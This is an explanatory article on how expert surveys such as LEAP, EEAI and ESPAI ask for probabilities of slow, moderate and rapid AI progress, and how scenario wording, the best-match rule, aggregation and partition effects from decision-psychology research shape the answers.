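# Asking experts for the probabilities of AI scenarios: how scenario definitions and survey length affect the answers

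## What a scenario question asks and who has answered one

A scenario question is a survey question that describes several possible futures and asks how likely each one is. Researchers have begun to use such questions to ask experts how fast they think artificial intelligence (AI) will advance. A typical question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, and the respondent divides 100% among the three. Each future gets a single percentage, which is easy to quote but harder to interpret. Its meaning depends on the wording of the descriptions, the list of futures on offer (the scenario set), the exact quantity the designers asked for, and how much patience the respondent had left.

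Most of what follows concerns three surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people make predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends questions to the same people every month. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (EEAI; Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a one-off study that asked five groups of people about AI progress and the American economy. The oldest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts has questioned AI researchers at intervals since 2016.

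### From the description to the score

The EEAI question gives respondents three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, in which it is a capable assistant, an effective collaborator, or a rival that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. None of these will match reality in every detail. For example, AI might by then write publishable novels but still be clumsy with a dishwasher. Karger and colleagues therefore asked respondents to use a best-match rule, under which the scenario closest to reality on balance counts as the one that happened, even if some of its details turn out false.

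The respondent then splits 100% among the three scenarios. Each share is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person believes something. Someone who puts rain tomorrow at 70% should think 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Because 2030 will happen only once, nobody can check such a number against a frequency, as they could with a loaded die. But they can check a person's record over many questions to see whether about 70% of the things that person rated at 70% came true.

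The shares must add up to 100% because designers intend the options to be mutually exclusive (no two can both happen) and exhaustive (one of them must happen). For a roll of a die, "odd" and "even" meet both conditions, while "even" and "above three" fail both, since a four fits both options and a one fits neither. The AI scenarios meet the conditions only because the best-match rule assigns every possible 2030 to one of the three. A designer could instead add a catch-all option for every future that the scenarios leave out, so that someone who expects something quite unlike all three could assign probability to it.

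Next the researchers combine the answers. For most forecasts they take the median, the middle answer when all are ranked, because a few extreme answers barely change it. But the medians for a set of scenarios may not add up to 100. Suppose three respondents answer 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70 for slow, moderate and rapid. The medians are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to 50. The averages are about 33, 37 and 30, which add up to 100. For this reason, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported averages for scenarios, although it used medians for most other questions. Karger and colleagues also average the scenario probabilities in their main results. However, people with extreme views affect an average more than a median. A reader who compares an average from one survey with a median from another may also see a difference that comes only from how the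 answers were combined.

Testing a forecast requires a procedure for establishing what happened, called the resolution. A question about American unemployment in March 2026, for instance, resolves when the government publishes the figure for that month. No statistical office will publish which AI scenario came true, so the EEAI question uses an imaginary panel of experts who look at the world at the end of 2030 and choose the best match. Designers differ on whether respondents should estimate the chance of the scenario itself, the chance that such a panel will favour it, or the share of the panel that will choose it. The blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that even an ideal reasoner should give different numbers for these.

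Once a question has resolved, a scorer can grade the forecast by squared error, a method that goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each option, the scorer takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for the scenario that happened, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the squares:

score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Someone who answered 40/45/15 scores 0.40² + 0.55² + 0.15² = 0.485 if "moderate" wins, and 1.085 if "rapid" wins. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

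Squaring the distance between report and outcome rewards honesty. If a person believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were the distance itself, a person who believes 60% would do best to report 100%. Statisticians call a rule that makes the honest report the best one a proper scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues tie LEAP's accuracy prizes to such rules, and cite earlier work in which this kind of incentive produced more accurate forecasts than no incentive. However, the scenario questions resolve only at the end of 2030, so nobody has a score on them yet, and a prize that far away is probably a weak reason to think hard.

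### Why describe a whole future?

Questions about measurable quantities are easier to resolve than scenarios because anyone can look up the answer. LEAP includes many such questions, including one on the highest score that an AI model will reach on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. But a high score in mathematics doesn't show whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, or whether a company can hand its customer service over to software. The EEAI scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (the ability to carry out long tasks independently) and robotics together. Murphy and colleagues similarly describe LEAP's scenarios as "bundles of outcomes".

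A scenario lets respondents give the probability of a combination of abilities directly. That probability can't be worked out from separate questions about each ability. If a respondent gives each of five abilities a 30% chance of arriving, the chance that all five arrive could be anything from zero to 30%, depending on how the respondent thinks they are related.

Murphy and colleagues themselves complain that earlier AI surveys used loose criteria, so forecasters read the same question in different ways and people with opposite views could each claim to have been right. A scenario that runs to several paragraphs, with dozens of details, is vague enough to invite the same problems. Measurable questions are less likely to be misread, but the LEAP team still had to drop one about the use of AI in school lessons because so many respondents had misunderstood it.

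Scenarios also let researchers ask for conditional forecasts, which assume that one particular future happens. An unconditional forecast takes every possible future into account. For example, a farmer's conditional forecasts might be 100 tonnes of grain in a normal summer and 60 in a dry one. If the farmer puts the chance of a dry summer at 25%, the unconditional forecast should be 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90 tonnes. In general, the unconditional average is the sum of the conditional averages, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario.

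This matters for economics because a forecast about AI and growth combines two forecasts, one about the technology and one about its economic effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% a year without rapid AI progress and 6% with it. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and forecasts 2.4%, while the other gives it 50% and forecasts 4%. They disagree only about AI, but their overall forecasts make it look as if they disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues chose a conditional design to separate the two kinds of disagreement, partly in response to the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that experts mostly disagree about AI capabilities and much less about their economic consequences. The method assumes that respondents have roughly the same world in mind when they forecast growth "given rapid progress". If one pictures AI systems doing laboratory research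 around the clock and another pictures better chatbots, their disagreement about AI will look like a disagreement about economics in the data.

Researchers can also use the link between conditional and unconditional forecasts to check for careless answers. EEAI respondents gave medians, which are less tightly constrained than averages, but an unconditional median must still lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians. Karger and colleagues wrote to respondents whose forecasts broke this rule and let them revise. If they did not, the team excluded their forecasts for that outcome from the main analysis.

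### Who has answered

The first LEAP survey went out in June 2025, and the institute released the first results on 10 November 2025. It plans to run surveys every month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit people a policymaker would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. The panel's public sample is more diligent than most because it was drawn largely from people who had already worked hard on the institute's earlier projects.

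EEAI ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and drew on similar groups, with economists as the main target. The numbers in the table come from Murphy and colleagues and Karger and colleagues. The LEAP column counts everyone who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | LEAP | EEAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | no separate group |
| Economists | 68 | 69 |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 27 |
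| AI policy researchers | 119 | 25 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 38 |
| General public | 1,400 | 401 |

A LEAP survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of participation. EEAI took much longer, eight hours on average, and paid experts $100 an hour for up to ten hours, with extra prizes for the best explanations of their forecasts.

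LEAP's main strength is that it can ask the same panel a question again, so researchers can see whether people have changed their minds, while one-off surveys only allow comparisons between different groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the eighth wave repeated a question from the first, on AI's impact on society by 2040. In February 2026, 231 experts on LEAP's panel also answered a shortened version of the EEAI survey, including its scenarios.

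Neither group of respondents was a random sample of experts. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. They kept 121 after checking credentials. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those on the invitation list. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study for general readers, calls them "leading economists", which fits some better than others. While 58% had at least 1,000 citations, only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists that the team had tried to recruit. To compensate, the team gave more weight to economists whose experience levels and continents were underrepresented. It did not do this for the smaller groups, whose answers describe only the people who took part.

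LEAP has a similar problem. Among its respondents, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of the people invited. (The team counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties.) Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the experts on these and other traits and found that the overall picture hardly changed. This suggests that the traits they could measure did not distort the results much, but people with stronger opinions about AI may still have been more willing to join.

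ESPAI recruits researchers from the proceedings of leading AI conferences and asks mainly about milestones, such as when machines will be able to do a given task. It does not offer a set of whole futures to choose from. Its organisers have kept the questions nearly the same since 2016, with new rounds in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents, many times the number of experts in either of the other surveys. With that many people, organisers can give different versions of a question to different groups and compare the answers, which is hard with 69 economists. Respondents' pay does not depend on accuracy, and here too the people who answer may be unusual. Murphy and colleagues note that those who answered the first round had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not.

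## What goes into a scenario description

Respondents to LEAP and EEAI saw almost exactly the same three scenario descriptions. Each is roughly 300 words long and covers laboratories, software firms, recording studios, kitchens and factories. Karger and colleagues treat the scenarios as broad benchmarks rather than precise descriptions of 2030. The table gives the main thresholds from the full LEAP text, which Murphy and colleagues published.

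| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; new solutions to hard problems are rare | Automated labs with human assistants make quick but incremental advances | Years of research shrink to months, weeks or days |
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
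| Customer service | AI settles most complaints, working beside a human team | A company can replace nearly the whole team | No human agent does better than AI |
| Writing | Decent short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Household and office help | Well-defined errands of up to an hour; books a family holiday | Rebooks the holiday when plans change; runs business projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing house or film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
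| Household robots | Coffee and dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | The same chores in any American home, at human speed and without help | Chores and plumbing repairs in any home in the world, faster than most people |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |

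The differences between the columns vary from row to row. In software, the step from slow to moderate raises both the length of the job (from 8 hours to 5 working days) and the share of jobs that AI can handle (from half to almost all). The rapid scenario gives no job length and instead compares AI with the best human freelancer. For household robots, the chores are the same in the slow and moderate scenarios, but the speed, the variety of homes and the need for help differ. There is no particular reason to expect AI to reach the moderate level in both areas in the same year.

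Some details of the slow scenario are upper limits on what AI achieves. For example, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems, and humans still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. If AI passes these limits, that counts against the slow scenario, even if robots still can't load a dishwasher well.

People who read only the results usually see a much shorter description. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey with similar scenarios, summarizes the rapid scenario as AI that can match or surpass the best humans. The full LEAP text is less demanding in places. For example, its household robots only have to beat "most humans", rather than a professional cleaner or plumber.

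### Capability, cost and reliability

All the thresholds concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Driverless taxis that could safely go anywhere still count even if a government bans them. The text includes a warning that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI out of work it can do.

However, the scenarios also describe how people live with AI. In the slow scenario, writers are slightly more productive, and in the moderate one, people still run the boardrooms. Some respondents seem to have confused AI's progress with its effects on people's lives. Murphy and colleagues quote a panellist who favoured slow progress because "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". This is mostly an argument about how quickly institutions change. Someone who reasons this way might give the slow scenario a high probability while expecting AI itself to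 improve quickly.

A capability also counts only if its computing cost doesn't exceed the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". It isn't clear whether this means the time the professional would need or the time AI needs. For a programmer who earns $60 an hour and needs eight hours for a job that AI finishes in 20 minutes, the limit would be $480 under the first reading and $20 under the second. The condition also leaves out the price of hardware, so a household robot could qualify however much it costs to buy.

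Finally, AI has to do the task reliably, which typically means at least as reliably as people who did it professionally in 2025. (The EEAI version leaves out the year, so the standard could rise if AI helps professionals improve.) This standard fits some parts of the scenarios better than others. The slow scenario's robot needs occasional human guidance to load a dishwasher, and a professional housekeeper who needed that help wouldn't be considered reliable. Presumably the specific description overrides the general rule here, but respondents had to infer this.

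### What the best-match rule does to a probability

Because the best-match rule asks only which scenario is closest overall, it changes what the resulting percentage means, by more than one might expect.

Consider a simplified scenario with five domains and one threshold in each. A respondent thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching each threshold by 2030, and that success in one domain tells us nothing about success in another. The probability that AI reaches all five is

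0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

or 8%. The probability that it reaches at least three is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68

or 68%, once the unrounded terms are added. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four domains succeed. So the same beliefs give 8% if every detail must come true, and 68% if a majority is enough. A reader who hears "68%" and imagines a world in which all five things have happened will overestimate the chance of that world by a factor of more than eight.

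The gap depends on how closely the domains are linked. If AI reaches either all the thresholds or none, both probabilities are 60%. The domains are probably only partly linked, because better models help with both software and research but don't by themselves improve a robot's hands.

Respondents could also judge which scenario is closest without counting domains. Someone who cares mainly about research and software might require success in both, which has a probability of 36%, or in at least one, which has a probability of 84%. The surveys don't tell respondents how to weigh the domains. LEAP asks them to choose the scenario that fits "in sum". EEAI asks separately which kind of ability, such as creativity or robotics, matters most for the economy, but doesn't use the answers to define the best match.

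The middle of three scenarios can be the closest match overall even when it is wrong about most domains. For example, if AI reaches the rapid threshold in two domains, the moderate threshold in one, and only the slow threshold in the other two, "moderate" may well be the closest. A forecast of "moderate" therefore covers both steady progress in every domain and a mix of very capable software and much less capable robots. These two outcomes would probably have quite different effects on, say, wages for programmers and cleaners.

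Karger and colleagues report that the economists in EEAI gave the moderate scenario an average probability of 47.4%, the slow scenario 38.6% and the rapid scenario 14.0%. The 47.4% is the probability that a panel of experts would find the moderate scenario the closest of the three descriptions. The economists' probability that robots will load any American dishwasher, AI will write publishable novels and taxis will drive themselves everywhere could be far lower, because all three would have to happen. The 38.6% also includes any future in which AI falls short of the slow scenario, since the survey offered no lower option.

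People easily lose this qualification when they report the results. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that an online announcement of LEAP put the average expert's probability of a "rapid" scenario at 23% without mentioning the best-match rule. (The question had actually asked about shares of a future panel.) The announcement listed prize-worthy novels and new cancer cures next to the figure, as if the 23% applied to them directly. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied that the results should include the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

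### Why detail can be persuasive

Every extra requirement makes a scenario less likely to come true in full, but it can also make the scenario easier to believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and gave the classic demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

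To check whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman changed the shorter option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. The error became less common, but 57% of respondents still made it.

Another of their experiments is closer to a survey of experts. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. There were 115 analysts in total. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Each analyst saw only one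 version, so nobody could have misread one option by comparing it with the other. The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, and the analysts seem to have judged how coherent the story was instead of how many events had to happen.

The rapid scenario also reads like a story. In it, a single AI agent writes a prize-worthy novel, turns it into a film, negotiates the contracts and plans the marketing, while other agents run the publisher and the studio. This is much easier to picture than "AI surpasses humans at most tasks", and such details probably affect some respondents' answers.

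Still, the effect in LEAP and EEAI could be small. Respondents saw all three descriptions together, and all three are long and vivid. If detail makes each one more believable, the effects may largely cancel out because the shares must add up to 100%.

Under the best-match rule, an extra detail can legitimately raise a scenario's probability, whereas it could only lower the probability or leave it unchanged if every detail had to come true. Adding "AI can draft emails" to the rapid scenario, for example, would make it slightly more similar to almost any future. So if respondents gave a longer description a higher probability than a shorter one, that alone would not prove that they had reasoned badly.

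### How respondents read the same words

The scenarios list things that AI can do, but they don't make clear whether the list is complete. Bouchard noted that some people will take the listed feats as everything AI can do, while others will take them as a few examples out of thousands. On the narrow reading, a robot built only to load dishwashers and make coffee would be enough, whereas on the broad reading the robot could presumably also wipe the table and put away the shopping. The slow scenario supports both readings. It begins by saying that AI can carry out fairly standard tasks that people do in homes and factories, which sounds broad, but later it mentions only coffee and dishwashers for the home.

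Partly for this reason, people disagree widely about how much progress the slow scenario describes. Bouchard considered it close to, if not already, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that most of the listed abilities seemed close to what AI could already do in 2025. He took the scenario to mean that AI does some of the tasks in a job without replacing the worker, whereas Bouchard thought it meant automating research assistants, programmers and travel agents. Connacher Murphy added that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Surveys of AI researchers have encountered a similar difference between automating "tasks" and automating "occupations".

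Murphy and colleagues summarised the slow scenario as a plateau close to current abilities. One of their panellists thought the moderate scenario was "completely achievable even today" if the latest technology were properly integrated, but was less sure about the robots.

Robots are the best evidence that the slow scenario requires real progress. In a comment on the post by titotal, Bouchard cited three forecasts:

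- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a reliable and general household robot in mid-2032, going by the median date.
- Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley with a reputation for optimism, thought a general-purpose humanoid for household chores was about a decade away.
- Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 expected automation to take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes within ten years.

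Bouchard concluded from this that the slow scenario was more optimistic than the optimists' forecasts. That seems too strong, because a "reliable and general" robot sounds more like the moderate scenario, while the slow one allows a robot that works slowly, in a familiar kitchen and with some help. But the forecasts make it hard to describe the slow scenario as no change from 2025.

Reliability causes a similar problem. Bouchard observed that some people will say AI can do a task if it succeeds 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, while others will insist on 99.9% or more. A kitchen robot that handles 40 dishes a day would mishandle about two a day at 95% success, but only about one every 25 days at 99.9%. Many of the LEAP panellists who expected slow progress thought reliability would be a difficult standard for advanced systems to meet, so they probably used something like the stricter threshold.

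In an even clearer case, two panellists expected nearly the same thing from AI but described it with different scenarios when explaining their forecasts. Both relied on a trend from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. Murphy and colleagues quote one panellist who expected, on this trend, that AI would do tasks worth weeks or months of human work by 2030, and who thought that this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world". The other used the trend to predict weeks or months of work by the late 2020s, and offered this as an argument for *rapid* progress.

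LEAP's designers tested a version of the question that also described current AI capabilities, which might have given respondents a common starting point. Connacher Murphy told critics that such additions make a survey longer, which lowers the quality of answers. EEAI instead included a short quiz on what AI could already do, but this measures the differences in respondents' knowledge without removing them.

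Respondents who agree on every threshold still have to account for uneven progress. The survey text acknowledges that they may expect slow progress in some abilities and faster progress in others, and many did. Murphy and colleagues found that robotics was the limitation panellists agreed on most. A roboticist on the panel had "serious doubts" about how quickly robots would improve, however good their "brain" became, and most of those who expected moderate progress also saw robotics as a limitation. One panellist forecast rapid progress in most domains but only moderate progress in robotics, and added that the public would remain divided about AI's capabilities because it would do some tasks remarkably well and fail at closely related ones.

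### How the scenarios compare with AI in 2025 and 2026

Software is the easiest domain to compare with the scenarios because METR also measures tasks in hours of human work. According to the METR figure behind one of the EEAI quiz questions, in August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people up to 2 hours and 17 minutes in about half of its attempts. The slow scenario requires AI to handle about half of the freelance jobs that take 8 hours. On this measure, AI had not reached the slow threshold in software in 2025, although some panellists thought it had.

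The Forecasting Research Institute noted in its report on LEAP's eighth wave that, in May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with an 80% success rate. These tasks were longer and the standard was stricter. AI can do even longer tasks if we accept more failures, so it may by then have reached or passed the slow threshold for software. It was still some distance from the moderate threshold, which requires completing almost all jobs of up to five days.

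Such figures go out of date quickly. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April, the best result at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and Mythos more than doubled it less than three weeks later. The median expert in that wave expected a record of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8-hour tasks by 2028. METR's tasks also differ from freelance jobs, which often start with a vague request from a client.

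Research is harder to place in a scenario because its thresholds contain no numbers. The slow scenario differs from the other two in whether AI finds new solutions to hard problems. Mathematics has many test scores, but a high score on problems with known answers doesn't show that AI does this. The rapid scenario's examples are materials for storing energy and personalised cancer cures, which need experiments that take time however fast the AI works. Even a series of new mathematical proofs would therefore not place all of research in the rapid scenario.

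Household robots will probably lag behind software. The Metaculus and Morgan Stanley forecasts that Bouchard cited put a general-purpose robot in 2032 or later. If they are right, household robots may still be close to the slow scenario in 2030, even if software has moved well beyond it.

Writing and everyday assistance take more judgement to assess. The line between the slow and moderate scenarios for writing depends on how much editing a novel needs, which editors will disagree about. An assistant that can work on code for hours might also be able to rearrange a family holiday during an airline strike, but success in software doesn't prove it, because it is much easier to test code for bugs than to check whether a hotel was a good choice.

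Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI has reached the rapid threshold in research, the moderate one in software and only the slow one in household robots. If the panel members weighted these domains equally and scored slow, moderate and rapid as 1, 2 and 3, the average would be 2. They would choose "moderate", even though only software fits that description. A member who cared most about scientific discovery could reasonably choose "rapid", and one who thought that AI must also be able to do housework could choose "slow", even if they all agreed on what AI can do. A forecaster who had correctly predicted progress in every domain could still get a poor score because the panel weighted the domains differently.

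## How many scenarios to offer and what range they should cover

Under the best-match rule, each scenario covers every future that is closer to it than to the other scenarios. Suppose we could rate AI at the end of 2030 on a scale from 0 (no better than in 2025) to 10, and the slow, moderate and rapid descriptions scored 3, 6 and 9. "Slow" would then cover everything up to 4.5, "moderate" would cover 4.5 to 7.5, and "rapid" would cover the rest. Slow progress would therefore include a future in which AI stops improving altogether, and rapid progress would include one in which AI goes far beyond the rapid description.

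The borders lie halfway between neighbouring descriptions, so changing one scenario's description can also change which futures count as its neighbours. If the designer replaces the slow description with one at 0, the border with "moderate" drops from 4.5 to 3. A future at 4 then counts as moderate instead of slow, even though the description of "moderate" hasn't changed. Adding a fourth scenario at 0 avoids this problem, because only the futures below 1.5 move to the new scenario, and the same futures as before count as moderate or rapid.

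Without a best-match rule, futures below the lowest scenario have no obvious place. Consider a respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI falls short of the slow description, and chances of 30%, 40% and 10% that it roughly fits the slow, moderate and rapid ones. The same beliefs can produce three sets of answers:

| Design | Slower than slow | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
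| Best-match rule | not offered | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Catch-all option for slower futures | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Neither | not offered | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the respondent ignores the missing futures and scales up the other three shares until they total 100%. Another respondent might put the missing 20% under "slow" without being told to, and the researchers couldn't tell which approach a respondent had taken.

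A catch-all option doesn't combine easily with the best-match rule, because one of the described scenarios is always the closest and "none of these" would never apply. A designer who wants both has to specify how far AI must fall short of the slow scenario before the catch-all applies, which amounts to writing a fourth scenario.

Psychologists have found since the 1970s that the probabilities people give depend partly on the list of options. The discussion so far has assumed that respondents have fixed beliefs and only need options that match them.

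### What people do with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car won't start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People who saw the full tree imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Others did the same with three branches removed from the tree.

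If the list made no difference, all the cases from the three missing branches would go to "all other problems". For example, if people with the full tree gave 45 cases to those branches and 5 to "all other problems", people with the shorter tree would give about 50 to "all other problems". In the experiments, this branch grew by much less, and people gave most of the remaining cases to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same error.

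The researchers also found that people gave a branch more importance when it was split into two branches. Adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects.

One explanation is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and few come to mind for "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives: that people are unsure which causes belong in which branch, and that they trust the experimenter to have listed everything important. They found that the difficulty of thinking of unlisted causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the categories sometimes makes it worse.

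Survey designers therefore can't assume that a "some other outcome" option will collect all the probability that belongs there. An expert who believes that a chip shortage, a lack of training data or a ban might each stall AI may not think of them all when the form describes only three scenarios, in all of which AI progresses.

### Describing an option in more detail, or splitting it

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

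P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support. When a description lists components of an event ("heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" instead of "natural causes"), its support generally rises, because the list brings to mind cases that people would otherwise overlook. Suppose the short description has a support of 3, the longer one has 4, and the alternative, unnatural causes, has 2. The judged probability rises from 60% to 67%, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect.

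The formula implies that the probabilities of two complementary options add up to 100%, but that the probabilities of three or more options can add up to more when people judge them separately. In one test, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Because the digit came from each person's own telephone number, people had no reason to think the researchers had picked it for being especially common.

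Idson, Krantz and colleagues later disputed part of the theory in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. They found that even two complementary judgements do not always add up to 100%, and that some totals were higher and others lower. LEAP and EEAI respondents have to make their shares add up to 100%, so their answers would not show a similar inconsistency. Any extra probability they give to one scenario has to come from another.

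Under support theory, a longer description of "slow" should raise its share. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that the layout of the options can matter more than the description. They asked people how likely different business schools were to be the next to top *Business Week*'s ranking. Calling the event "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" did not produce higher probabilities than calling it "a school other than Wharton". The schools were obvious candidates, so the longer description probably reminded nobody of anything. But the total rose significantly when each of these schools had its own line and people judged the lines one at a time.

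If this also happens in AI surveys, splitting a "slow" scenario into "no progress" and "slow progress" could raise the total probability respondents assign to those outcomes, even if every respondent had already thought of both.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen argued that people start by giving each option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They called this starting point an "ignorance prior". It is one third with three options and one fifth with five. The final answer therefore depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

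Even the grammar of a question can affect how people divide up the possibilities. In a 2003 study, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some students at the University of Chicago for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, and the median answer was 30%. Other students were asked about the same event, but as the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This wording suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and the median answer was 15%, close to one seventh.

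*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reviews this work and describes two of Fox and Clemen's experiments that are closer to a scenario question, because respondents saw an explicit list of options. In one, Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise probability assessment, how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them divided their probability among five ranges, of which only the top one was above 1,000. For the other half, four of the five ranges were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

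In the other experiment, MBA students with some training in probability judged where two stock indices, the American NASDAQ and the Jakarta Stock Index, would stand at the end of the year. One set of four ranges covered values of 4,000 or below with a single range, and the other set covered them with three.

- For the Jakarta index, about which the median student reported knowing nothing, the median probability of 4,000 or below was 25% with one range and 75% with three. These are exactly the answers that equal shares would give.
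- For the NASDAQ, which the students knew fairly well, it was 25% with one range and 50% with three.

The last digit of each student's telephone number decided which set of ranges went with which index, and the students wrote the names of the indices on the form themselves, so they could see that the ranges were not the experimenters' hint about likely values. This precaution is useful because respondents often reasonably assume that a designer has chosen options that cover the plausible values. Someone who reads a LEAP scenario labelled "slow" has no such reason to disregard the designers' choice.

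Fox and Clemen concluded in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that the bias shrinks as people learn more about the subject, but that even top experts in decision analysis show it. They also argued that the older explanations of the fault-tree results, such as forgotten causes and unclear categories, can't fully account for the bias.

### How well the finding has held up

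In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They registered their methods in advance, and their sample was larger than the four original samples combined. In the table, "case" means wording that suggests two possibilities (it happens or it doesn't), and "class" means wording that suggests a longer list of possibilities.

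| Question | Original result (case / class) | New result (case / class) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 30% / 15% | 24% / 15% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 69% / 71% | 60% / 71% |
| An applicant gets a job | 40% / 23% | 70% / 50% |
| Share of people who bet on one stock beating 29 others | 23% / 11% | 21% / 24% |

The first three rows contain medians. In the weekday question, the longer list should raise answers, because five of the seven days are weekdays, and it did. This makes it harder to argue that "class" wording just makes everything sound less likely. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, but most of the effects were smaller than in the original. In the hottest-day question, the standardised difference between the groups was less than half the original estimate.

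The result for the bet did not replicate. People chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one particular company's shares rose more than any other's in the Dow Jones index. Some participants in the original study received what they had chosen, but the choice in the new study was hypothetical. A related question about the probability that the stock would come first also showed no reliable difference overall, though one of two statistical tests found a difference among people who answered that question before any other. Each participant in the new study answered all the questions, so earlier questions may have affected later answers, but the evidence for this comes from a subgroup analysis and could be due to chance.

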